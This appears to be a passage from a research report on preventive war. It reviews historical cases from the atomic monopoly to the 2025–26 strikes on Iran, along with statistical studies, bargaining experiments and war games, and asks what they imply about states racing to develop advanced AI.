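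The question of preventive war came up again under Eisenhower, who had already told Dulles he feared the cost of endless deterrence. In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the government consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. Eisenhower refused, and official policy that autumn explicitly rejected preventive war.

#### Why the government refused

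Part of the explanation is that the monopoly was militarily much weaker than it sounded. The United States had about 9 bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, stresses how little use Truman could make of them. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs set up a committee to judge what an atomic air offensive could do. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee concluded in May 1949 that even atomic strikes on seventy cities would not be enough to beat the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs wrote that assumption into their war plan. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in response. By the time the United States had enough bombs for a decisive blow, the Soviet Union had some of its own.

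*NSC 68* drew the same distinction between a lead and usable power. It judged that the United States could probably deliver a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war, but that this was "not sufficient by itself" to improve its position in the Cold War. Victory would also have brought the problem of governing a ruined country, which Eisenhower raised in 1954 when he asked his officers what they would do with a devastated territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

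Moral objections also played a part and, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, probably mattered most. The study credits the reasoning of George Kennan, the diplomat whose ideas shaped the policy of containment. He expected Stalin to take far fewer risks than Hitler had.

The government also had an alternative to war. The National Security Council considered four options: continuing present policy, isolation, war, and rapidly building up the strength of the non-communist world. It recommended the build-up, hoping to change the world situation "by means short of war". The Korean War broke out two months after the review reached Truman, and Congress then funded rearmament on a scale that had seemed impossible in the spring.

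Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) is the best-known study of how the shifting balance of power affected policy. He finds that preventive thinking was common among senior officials and influenced American conduct, though it never became policy. In late 1950, with rearmament barely under way, officials avoided steps in Korea that might widen the war. By 1953 they had many more bombs and were more willing to threaten escalation. On this reading, the balance of power affected the government's willingness to take risks, which changed most in the years when its advantage was greatest.

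The "critical date" of 1954 passed without an attack by either side. By then the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Its numerical lead had grown, but it was losing its safety from atomic attack, the advantage that officials most wanted to keep. Measuring an AI lead in months could be misleading in the same way if what matters is whether the follower has reached a particular ability.

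Restraint left the United States permanently exposed to Soviet weapons and committed to a costly arms race, but it avoided a war that might have killed millions. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes from the wider record that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed he could dominate it safely.

### The United States and China's bomb, 1963–64

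Ten years later the United States faced the same question about a weaker rival. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, reported that President John F. Kennedy considered a Chinese nuclear capability perhaps the most serious problem facing the world. Mao Zedong had spoken lightly of surviving a nuclear war, so officials worried about his intentions as well as his weapons.

In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Under President Lyndon Johnson, a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, examined the case for an attack and advised against it. He judged that China would remain far weaker than the United States and would probably use its bomb cautiously. Bombing the known sites would delay the programme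 by a few years at best, and officials could not be sure they knew all the sites.

That doubt was justified. In August 1964 American intelligence spotted the test site but judged that China probably lacked enough nuclear material to test before the end of the year. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China was using enriched uranium from a plant whose output they had underestimated.

On 15 September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. They preferred to let China's test happen, though they would reconsider if fighting broke out between the United States and China for another reason. Bundy then spoke to the Soviet ambassador about possible joint action, but the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as a given. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

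The shift Kennedy feared therefore took place in full, but it did not lead to war. In 1972 President Richard Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations with a government his predecessors had considered bombing. In terms of the four questions about attacking, officials believed the shift was real, but they doubted that force would stop it and did not think the danger justified an attack.

### Israel's attack on Osirak in 1981

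Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France in the 1970s. Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and they pressed France to cancel the sale. In 1979 an explosion damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse, and many observers attribute the explosion to Israel.

The problem grew urgent as the date for fueling the reactor approached, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin was sure of the danger, but several of his senior officials were not, and the heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, opposed the attack. On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed the reactor in under two minutes with eight aircraft and lost none. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

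The attack fully achieved its immediate aim, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that its effect on Iraq's nuclear programme was mixed. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no dedicated weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. Iraq had lost the plutonium route and turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder, and it ran the programme badly. Even so, ten years after the attack, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

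Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, later thanked the Israeli general whose air force had carried out the strike. Critics answer that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt. Nobody can settle whether Iraq would have been closer to a bomb in 1990 with or without the strike. The Gulf War of 1991 and the years of intrusive inspection that followed ended the programme.

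The strike removed a visible facility and led Iraq to replace it with hidden ones. The AI equivalent would be a government moving its work to military sites after losing a large commercial data centre.

### The attacks on Iran from June 2025

By 2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60% purity, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons need. Israeli leaders said Iran was close to a bomb and they had to act before it was too late. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. These positions were compatible, since the agencies also thought Iran could make a weapon quickly if it chose to. The agencies put the time needed at three to six months, according to a May 2026 Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

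Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, on 12 June. The inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

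#### What the first attack delayed

The twelve days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. LB.ua reports that American intelligence then raised its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb to between nine and twelve months. The bombing therefore gained about six months. The estimate counts from a decision to build a weapon, and no evidence has emerged that Iran has made that decision, so it is not a forecast of when Iran will have a bomb.

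Most of Iran's highly enriched uranium seems to have survived the bombing. According to Castanet's report *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA had last counted 440.9 kilograms at 60% purity, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites but admitted them to undamaged ones. European governments had UN sanctions restored, and in response Iran stopped carrying out a new inspection agreement.

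The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) described an IAEA report dated 27 February 2026, in which the agency admitted it did not know the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan. On 26 February, talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva had ended without a deal.

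#### The second attack and its consequences

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much larger war. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, lists aims that ranged from destroying Iran's missiles to ensuring it could never have a nuclear weapon. Prevention was thus one of several motives, which fits Levy's caution about naming a war after a single cause.

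The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies around the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. On 17 June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July and the conflict was still unresolved in late November. By then the US Defense Department put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion.

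Two months of this war did not change the American estimate of nine to twelve months. According to sources cited by LB.ua, this was because the second campaign mainly hit conventional forces, leaders and the arms industry. The remaining uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach, so a serious further delay might require destroying or removing it. American officials considered ground raids to do so. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more hopeful, because Iran had lost much of the air defence that protected its nuclear sites. Israel's killing of leading Iranian nuclear scientists may also have slowed the work in ways that such estimates capture poorly.

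In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a site President Donald Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. Reuters reported that in November the IAEA told its members it did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether it held nuclear material. At a meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

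Seventeen months after the first attack, the attackers had wrecked the known plants but knew less than before about what remained of Iran's nuclear program. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, this uncertainty could lead them to attack again on suspicion. It is too early to say whether the strikes made Iran's leaders more determined to get a bomb, as the Osirak strike did Iraq's, or convinced them that trying was too dangerous.

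### Do states jump through windows?

| Case | Position of the worried state | Attacked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Ahead of Russia, but facing two enemies | Yes | Beat Russia, lost the war |
| Japan, 1941 | Behind and falling further back | Yes | Total defeat |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Ahead | No | Arms race without war |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Far ahead | No | Chinese bomb, later better relations |
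| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Ahead | Limited strike | Reactor destroyed, secret programme begun |
| Israel, United States and Iran, from 2025 | Far ahead | Strikes, then war | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984) argues that they usually do not. It was written when many Americans feared that a Soviet advantage in missiles would tempt Moscow to attack. Lebow found that leaders seldom start a war because the military balance favours them, and are more likely to take great risks when they feel driven by urgent needs at home or abroad. The two American cases fit this well. So does Germany in 1905, which did not attack France even though Russia's defeat by Japan had left Russia severely weakened and Germany had a far better chance of winning than in 1914.

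Van Evera accepts that windows usually close peacefully, but thinks they cause enough wars to matter. He and Lebow disagree less than they seem to. Japan's leaders in 1941 saw an opportunity that would soon vanish and also felt cornered, and nobody can say what they would have done if they had held only one of these beliefs.

Copeland argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power concludes that it faces deep and inevitable decline. When there are several great powers, a declining state needs marked superiority before it will risk war, because it may have to fight the others as well or emerge too weak to face them. When there are only two, it may attack even if it is about equal to its rival. Germany in 1914 is his strongest case. The American atomic monopoly fits his theory less well, since the United States was dominant, feared decline and did not attack. He treats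 its tougher policy towards the Soviet Union after 1945 as a milder response to the same fear, because a state that can still slow its decline by building up its strength has no need to fight. Applied to AI, his theory would imply that the danger is greatest when a leader has run out of ways to stay ahead.

Schweller claims that authoritarian leaders have often preferred preventive war, and that no democracy has ever started one. Democracies facing decline have instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. He does not claim that every authoritarian state attacks, and notes that France under Napoleon III stood aside in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria and came to dominate Germany.

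Israel's strike in 1981 does not contradict Schweller, because he counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The war on Iran is harder to reconcile with his argument, because two democracies started it, partly to stop an Iranian bomb. But he argues that public opinion and institutions restrain democracies from preventive war only against strong opponents, and Iran was far weaker than its attackers. Levy considers the absolute claim too strong, but accepts that democracies are probably more constrained. He adds that American attitudes to preventive war have varied over time.

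This pattern is somewhat reassuring about the United States in a contest with China, because an American attack on a nuclear-armed China would be preventive war against a strong opponent, the kind that democracies have avoided. Schweller's argument is not a reason to expect the same restraint from an authoritarian state, whether it leads or trails, and it does not cover a covert or limited strike that officials expect to keep below the level of war.

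### How far the cases can be trusted

Historical cases are good evidence of how leaders reason, because diaries, minutes and war plans record what officials thought in private before they knew the outcome. These records show German, Japanese, American and Israeli officials comparing a war now with a worse position later, so the preventive motive is not just an invention of theorists. They also show errors in this reasoning, such as overrating the first attack or having no plan for what follows it.

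These cases are poor evidence of how often such reasoning leads to war. Historians study 1914 and 1941 because war came, and the atomic monopoly because the stakes were so high. A government that noticed a rival gaining on it, discussed the matter briefly and did nothing has left little to study. In the six cases here, two states refrained, two began general wars and two struck nuclear sites, but that does not imply that two-thirds of closing windows lead to an attack.

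The record of restraint is also incomplete, because leaders who considered attacking had reason to hide it. The cryptic planners Gentile describes are one example, and the debate over bombing China became widely known only when archives opened decades later. Some cases that look calm may have come close to war. Leaders who did attack had reason to exaggerate the danger afterwards. Jagow's recollection of Moltke dates from a time when Germans were arguing bitterly over who was to blame for the war.

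A decision not to fight a preventive war can have several explanations, even when it is well documented. In 1936 Britain and France let Germany send troops back into the Rhineland, its demilitarised border region. The usual explanation is weakness or wishful thinking. Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, argues that the British also feared that even a successful preventive war would leave an unstable and illegitimate peace. The two allies also saw different threats, since France worried about the German army and Britain about German bombers. Counting the case as a single power shift with a peaceful outcome would leave out most of what decided it.

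## Statistical studies of power shifts and attacks on weapons programmes

Researchers can estimate how often a closing window leads to war only if they count the windows that closed peacefully as well as the famous cases that ended in war. Several political scientists have tried this using long lists of country pairs or nuclear programmes.

### Power shifts in general

Some of this work tested Organski's claim that the danger of war peaks when a challenger catches up with the dominant state. Kim and Morrow (1992) reject it in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* They argue that if both sides foresee a shift, the rising state wins concessions steadily as it grows, so grievances do not build up. Reaching 70% of the declining state's strength should affect the rising state's demands in the same way as reaching 100% or 130%. In their model, war becomes more likely as its expected costs fall, and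 a rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk and dislikes existing arrangements.

They also argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. Great wars begin as small ones, such as Austria's attack on Serbia in 1914, and grow when other powers join in. Their statistical analysis showed that any estimate of a state's strength must include its allies. Declining states tend to look for allies, so a rival can overtake one of them in resources and still be weaker than that state and its allies combined. Similarly, a comparison of American and Chinese AI that left out the allies supplying chips and machinery could misjudge when one country would overtake the other.

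Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, noted that nobody had tested statistically how common the preventive motive is or whether it makes war more likely. He found that the motive was often present when countries went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Both findings can be true, because if one side is declining in half of all country pairs, about half of all wars will involve a declining side even if decline causes none of them.

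*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) used a different measure and reached a different result. Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, but researchers usually observe only the power it already has. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model of each state's future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the preventive explanation, provided that leaders expected roughly what the model predicted. Leaders' expectations can be badly wrong, as the American forecast of the first Soviet bomb test was.

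Averages may also hide the shifts that matter most. In the model from *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), an unlikely but extreme shift is more dangerous than a likely but milder one. The paper's historical evidence extends Lemke's study of major powers between 1816 and 1992, but it concerns a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. The prediction about extreme shifts matters more for AI, because many officials may think a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely but would be overwhelming if it came.

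Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) identified only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Preemptive war is a different category from preventive war, so this count is little evidence of how rare preventive war is. The First World War could belong in both categories, because German leaders feared Russia's immediate mobilisation as well as its long-term growth.

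*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) counts preemptive and preventive wars together and estimates that they made up 29% of 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, with a range of 19% to 33%. A government watching its AI lead shrink would need to know the share of declining states that went to war, which this estimate does not give.

### Who attacks nuclear programmes

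In nuclear cases, it is easier to identify the power shift a state feared and who stood to lose from it. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target was highly authoritarian, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

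Fuhrmann and Kreps' estimate of the effect of violent conflict is large but imprecise. The coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 when they re-ran the original data and code. If this is an ordinary logistic regression, the estimate implies that past violence multiplies the odds of a strike or a serious plan for one by about 17, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to more than 100.

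Most of the cases in the table below come from Fuhrmann's chapter *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from Malin (2009), in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, and the table also includes the recent attacks on Iran.

| Target | Struck during a war already under way | Struck outside such a war | Considered but not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
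| Germany | Allies, 1942–44 | | |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; US-led coalition, 1991 | Israel, 1981; United States, 1993; United States and Britain, 1998; US-led invasion, 2003 | |
| Iran | Iraq, 1984–88 | Israel and United States, from 2025 | |
| Syria | | Israel, 2007 | |
| Israel | Iraq, 1991 (missed) | | Egypt, 1967; Libya, 1981 |
| China | | | United States, 1963–64; Soviet Union, 1969 |
| South Africa | | | Soviet Union, 1970s |
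| Pakistan | | | India, 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 |
| India | | | Pakistan, 1984 |
| North Korea | | | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 |

Only states with nuclear weapons have struck a rival's programme outside an existing war, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Their targets were all weaker states without nuclear weapons, some of which have themselves struck a rival's programme during a war. These attackers resemble an AI leader trying to stop others from catching up. Egypt was more like an AI follower in 1967, when it planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear site but did not carry out the plan. It had no bomb and faced a neighbour about to have the only one in the region.

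Schub (2017) offers an explanation for this pattern in *Unfair fights*. In the standard bargaining model, the declining side attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is again the weight given to the next period. The right-hand side does not contain p₁, so the shift needed to cause war is the same whether the rising state starts weak or nearly as strong as the declining side.

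Schub changes two assumptions. He assumes that an attacker suffers smaller losses against a weak state than against a strong one, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make war with a weak state worthwhile. He also assumes that states dislike uncertain outcomes, and a war between equals is the most uncertain. He measures this uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the rising state's chance of winning. It is 0.25 when each side has an even chance and 0.09 when the rising state's chance is 10%. Both changes make attacks on much weaker rivals more likely.

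Schub's poster, an earlier version of the study, gives the data behind this claim. It covers 113 episodes in which a state faced a rival's nuclear programme, plus 16 shifts in capability among major powers, and measures relative strength by military spending. Egypt and Iraq were nearly equal, with Egypt holding 44% of their combined strength, and the model's baseline probability of preventive conflict was 16%. When the declining state held 98% of the combined strength, as the United States did against Iraq, the probability rose by an average of 21 percentage points, to about 37%.

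Schub concludes that the approach to parity between the United States and China is less dangerous than many people think, because only a large shift in power could make bargaining fail. An AI lead that changed the military balance modestly would not be a large enough shift, but AGI might be. His result also gives a follower a reason not to attack the leader, since war against a stronger opponent would do it great damage.

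Sobek, Foster and Robison find that a state's risk of being attacked grows as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. A state that intends to attack therefore has to do so before the programme is finished, and is under the most pressure to act near the end.

### Whether attacks slow the target down

In later work with Kreps, Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that gained the most time came well before the target was close to a weapon, when attacks are hardest to justify under international law. Together with Sobek and colleagues' finding, this means that states are most likely to attack when an attack is least likely to succeed.

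Malin counts campaigns instead of single raids and reports that six of nine destroyed their targets. He also lists six attacks that left important targets standing because intelligence was poor. Israel's strike on Osirak and Iraq's raids on the Iranian reactors at Bushehr appear on both lists, because an attacker can destroy a building without finding the rest of the programme. Malin adds that limited force does little to reduce a country's nuclear knowledge. This problem would be at least as serious with AI.

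### How often a foreseen shift ends in an attack

No study has counted every adverse shift that a state foresaw, so there is no single base rate for how often such shifts lead to war. For shifts in overall power, the best indication is Lemke's result, which implies that states with a preventive motive were not consistently more likely to go to war than states without one. War between a given pair of countries is rare in any year, so most of these shifts must have passed without war.

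Nuclear programmes allow a rougher but more concrete estimate. Nine states have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and nobody attacked the nuclear facilities of any of them before its first weapon, although rivals seriously considered attacking at least four (China, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea). Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran had their nuclear programmes attacked and have not built a weapon. In the last three, at least one attack came outside an existing war. Three of the 13 programmes, or 23%, were therefore attacked outside an existing war, and the figure would be lower if it included countries that gave up their programmes without being attacked.

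The share is smaller when counted by rivals who might have attacked. Strikes on nuclear sites outside an existing war have occurred between only six pairs of countries, such as Israel and Syria. Six is about 5% of Schub's 113 episodes, although the two lists do not cover exactly the same years or countries. Schub's own probabilities are higher, presumably because his measure of preventive conflict includes more than raids on nuclear sites.

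These figures count only attacks, so they understate how often the preventive motive affects what states do. A rival that did not attack may still have been unwilling to wait. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme. A deal that year, in which North Korea would receive civilian reactors and stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, temporarily ended the crisis. A data set of attacks records this as peace, even though the threat of an attack may have produced the deal. It also misses cases in which a government never starts a programme because it expects to be bombed, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

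Another difficulty, which Schub acknowledges, is selection, because states do not start nuclear programmes at random. If the weak states that start them are mostly those already on bad terms with a powerful enemy, part of the danger he attributes to unequal strength may come from that hostility.

Large, fast shifts are also scarce in the data. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Statistical studies of overall power therefore mostly measure the effect of small, slow changes, and a finding that these have little effect may not hold for a sudden change caused by AI.

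Their own theory identifies a cause of war that studies of power shifts could miss. A dominant state can restrict a weaker state's access to resources and cannot credibly promise to stop. The weaker state may then choose war even while its relative power is rising, if it expects to lose more from the restrictions than from fighting. They apply this to Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A researcher looking only at relative power would expect a rising state to wait, and could make the same mistake about an AI follower cut off from chips.

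### Comparison with the case histories

The statistics and the cases both indicate that states usually let windows close, but they are harder to reconcile on what holds states back. In the 2009 version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps report that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. Yet officials have often given these as reasons for holding back. India's leaders feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant, and President George W. Bush declined to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected a severe political reaction.

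This may be because the study counts serious plans to attack together with actual attacks. A government has to feel threatened before it draws up a plan, and the consequences of attacking may matter mainly when it decides whether to carry the plan out. The study lists India among the states that considered attacking, although fear of the consequences helped to stop it. If this explanation is right, the study is a better guide to which AI programmes would alarm a rival than to which ones a rival would attack.

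Some historical cases also do not fit Schub's finding about unequal strength. The United States did not attack a far weaker China in 1964, while Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 fought opponents at least as strong as they were. The statistics do not rule out such wars, but a probability calculated mainly from rivals' nuclear programmes is a poor guide to conflict between great powers.

### Why the nuclear record transfers poorly to AI

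The sample is small, and many of the cases involve Iraq. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would stall the programme, and Fuhrmann thinks this made them easier targets than Iran, which has many sites. An AI programme spread over several data centres would be more like Iran's in this respect.

The targets that states struck outside existing wars also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can. The nearest precedents are American talk of preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1950s and Soviet plans against China in 1969, neither of which led to an attack. The observed rate of attack between nuclear powers over a weapons programme is therefore zero, but this is based on very few cases.

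A nuclear programme also has a recognisable goal, the first bomb, after which an attack becomes much riskier. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a rival might not know when its last chance to attack had come, or might see every new model as that last chance. None of the attacked programmes was about to give its owner a worldwide monopoly. The American bomb project produced such a monopoly in 1945, but neither Germany nor Japan attacked it. No past case therefore shows what a follower would do if it knew that a leader was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

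## Experiments and war games

There has never been an AI race in which one side was about to win permanently, but researchers can simulate one. They have also tested a much simpler version of the problem, in which two strangers divide money while one of them grows stronger. Unlike historians, researchers can decide what the players know and change one condition at a time, but the players have little to lose.

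### Bargaining games in the laboratory

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play Fearon's model of preventive war for money. In each period, player A offers player B a share of a dollar. If B accepts, they split the dollar and A makes another offer in the next period. If B refuses, a computer lottery awards one player that dollar and every later one, at a cost of 20 cents to each player. B has a 70% chance of winning in the first period but only a 30% chance from the second period on. B is therefore in the position of a leader whose rival is catching up, and refusing the first offer is the equivalent of preventive war.

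Tingley varied how long the game was likely to last. After each period, the computer decided at random whether the pair would go on. Half of the students played a long game, with a 70% chance of another period, and half played a short one, with a 30% chance. The students played in groups of 12, and each played all 11 others once and then all of them again.

In the long game, fighting at once is worth $2.13 to B on average. Peace is worth at most $1.56, even if A gives B the whole first dollar, because A will keep most of every later one. The model therefore predicts that B will refuse any first offer. In the short game, fighting is worth only 80 cents, and a first offer of 73 cents is enough to prevent it.

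The table shows the share of first offers that B refused.

| First offers | Long game | Short game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

With practice, the students fought more often when the model predicted fighting, but their choices did not match it closely. In the long game they accepted more than a third of the offers that the model predicts they would refuse. In the short game, where the model predicts peace, they fought about half the time, partly because offers were low. The average offer in the short game was 63 cents the second time through, which is less than B needed. When Tingley looked only at offers of 70 cents or more, the gap in fighting between the two games was large and unlikely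 to be due to chance. Across all offers it was 12 percentage points and only weakly significant.

This result runs against the common belief that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. That holds in many games, because each player can punish the other later, but when power is shifting, a long future gives the declining side more to lose by waiting. McBride and Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, also found that a longer future led to more costly conflict. For AI, this suggests that a leader would be more tempted to attack if its officials thought the race would settle the balance of power for decades than if they expected the next breakthrough to change it again soon.

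The gap between the two games widened as the students became more familiar with them. Tingley also ran the long game with students in a course on game theory. Those who had already heard the lecture on repeated games refused first offers 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, but the margin of error runs from 5 points fewer to 25 points more, so there may be no effect. If the pattern is real, officials who have studied shifting power may be readier to attack than people new to the problem.

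The experiment is good evidence that the commitment problem can affect real choices when both sides know the odds, but much weaker evidence about how often governments would fight. A refusal cost a student 20 cents, and nobody told the students that they were leading countries or starting wars. Tingley suggests that military officers might respond differently, although he sees no reason why a longer future would have the opposite effect on them. Both games also had the same shift in power, so comparing them cannot show how many refusals came from the shift and how many from annoyance at a low offer.

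Two features of Tingley's experiment matter especially for AI. The students could not negotiate over the shift in power itself, which is the remedy Chadefaux's model favours, and Tingley suggests this for later experiments. The declining player also started out stronger, so the results do not directly apply to a follower that fears a leader will pull too far ahead to catch, because that follower would have to fight from the weaker position.

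### Public support for a strike

Leaders who want to attack a rival's programme may also need the public to accept the attack. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks 2013) reports experiments embedded in opinion polls in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents considered a military strike on a hypothetical country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was an autocracy, with all other details identical. Because the versions were randomly assigned, any difference in support must come from the type of government or from what respondents inferred from it.

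People were substantially less willing to strike a democracy, mainly because they saw it as less threatening and thought attacking it was less moral. Shared democracy had little effect on how costly they expected a strike to be, or how likely to fail. This adds to Schweller's argument that public opinion restrains democracies from preventive war. If the restraint depends on the target, American voters would be more willing to strike a Chinese programme than an equally advanced British one.

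Surveys in many other countries have since found a similar reluctance to attack democracies, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some argue that respondents picture democracies as white countries and that racism explains the result, but others contest this. The effect may also be weaker outside the West. In a survey experiment in Brazil and China, UN approval affected support for using force more than the target's type of government did. Once the researchers took UN approval into account, Chinese respondents did not distinguish between democracies and other states. The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so neither could expect the Council to authorise an attack on the other.

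No published survey experiment appears to replace the nuclear programme with an AI project. Such a survey would be simple to run, but its results might depend heavily on the wording. Most people know what a nuclear bomb does, but they may be less sure what an AI project could do. A respondent who reads that a rival is "months away from superintelligence" may imagine a weapon, while one who reads that a foreign company is training a more capable model may imagine a better chatbot. Perceived threat and morality drove the answers in Tomz and Weeks' polls, so these two descriptions of the same project could produce very different levels of support for a strike.

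Even a well-designed survey would measure only the public's first reaction. Respondents answer in private about an invented country, without seeing casualties on the news, facing an enemy's threats of retaliation, or hearing a president argue for the strike and an opposition party argue against it. Their answers also matter less for sabotage, which a government can carry out without public approval. The experiments are therefore better at showing which features of a target make an attack easier to justify than at predicting whether an attack will happen.

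### War games about AI races

Players in war games make a choice closer to the one officials would face. They act as governments or advisers, receive news of a crisis and decide what to do. The research organisation RAND calls its exercises on this subject "Day After AGI" games. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the organisation has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

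*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. Participants played advisers to the American president, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI. Participants who had begun by facing a rival that might overtake them now had evidence that their own side might already have won.

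Many of the participants' proposals aimed to speed up AI development. They often advocated investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims itself, since officials could not easily check the claims behind China's timetable and the American company's announcement.

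The participants disagreed about how valuable it would be to develop AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response, one so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

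The key findings that Predd and colleagues list do not include a military strike, although "countering" China's progress could cover sabotage. They do include the reasoning that would come before a strike. In the formal models, believing that the future prize is far larger than today's can make war worthwhile, and participants in these discussions who held that belief were more willing to accept instability. But unlike an experiment, the exercise did not assign beliefs at random, so people who already favoured confronting China may have found it easier to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage.

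The scenario also determined much of what the participants could discuss. It specified the Chinese programme, its 12-month target and the American company's claim, and the participants considered courses of action that their staffs presented. Because they advised only the American side, they did not have to face a Chinese reply. The exercise is therefore more informative about how American officials might frame the problem than about how a crisis would unfold.

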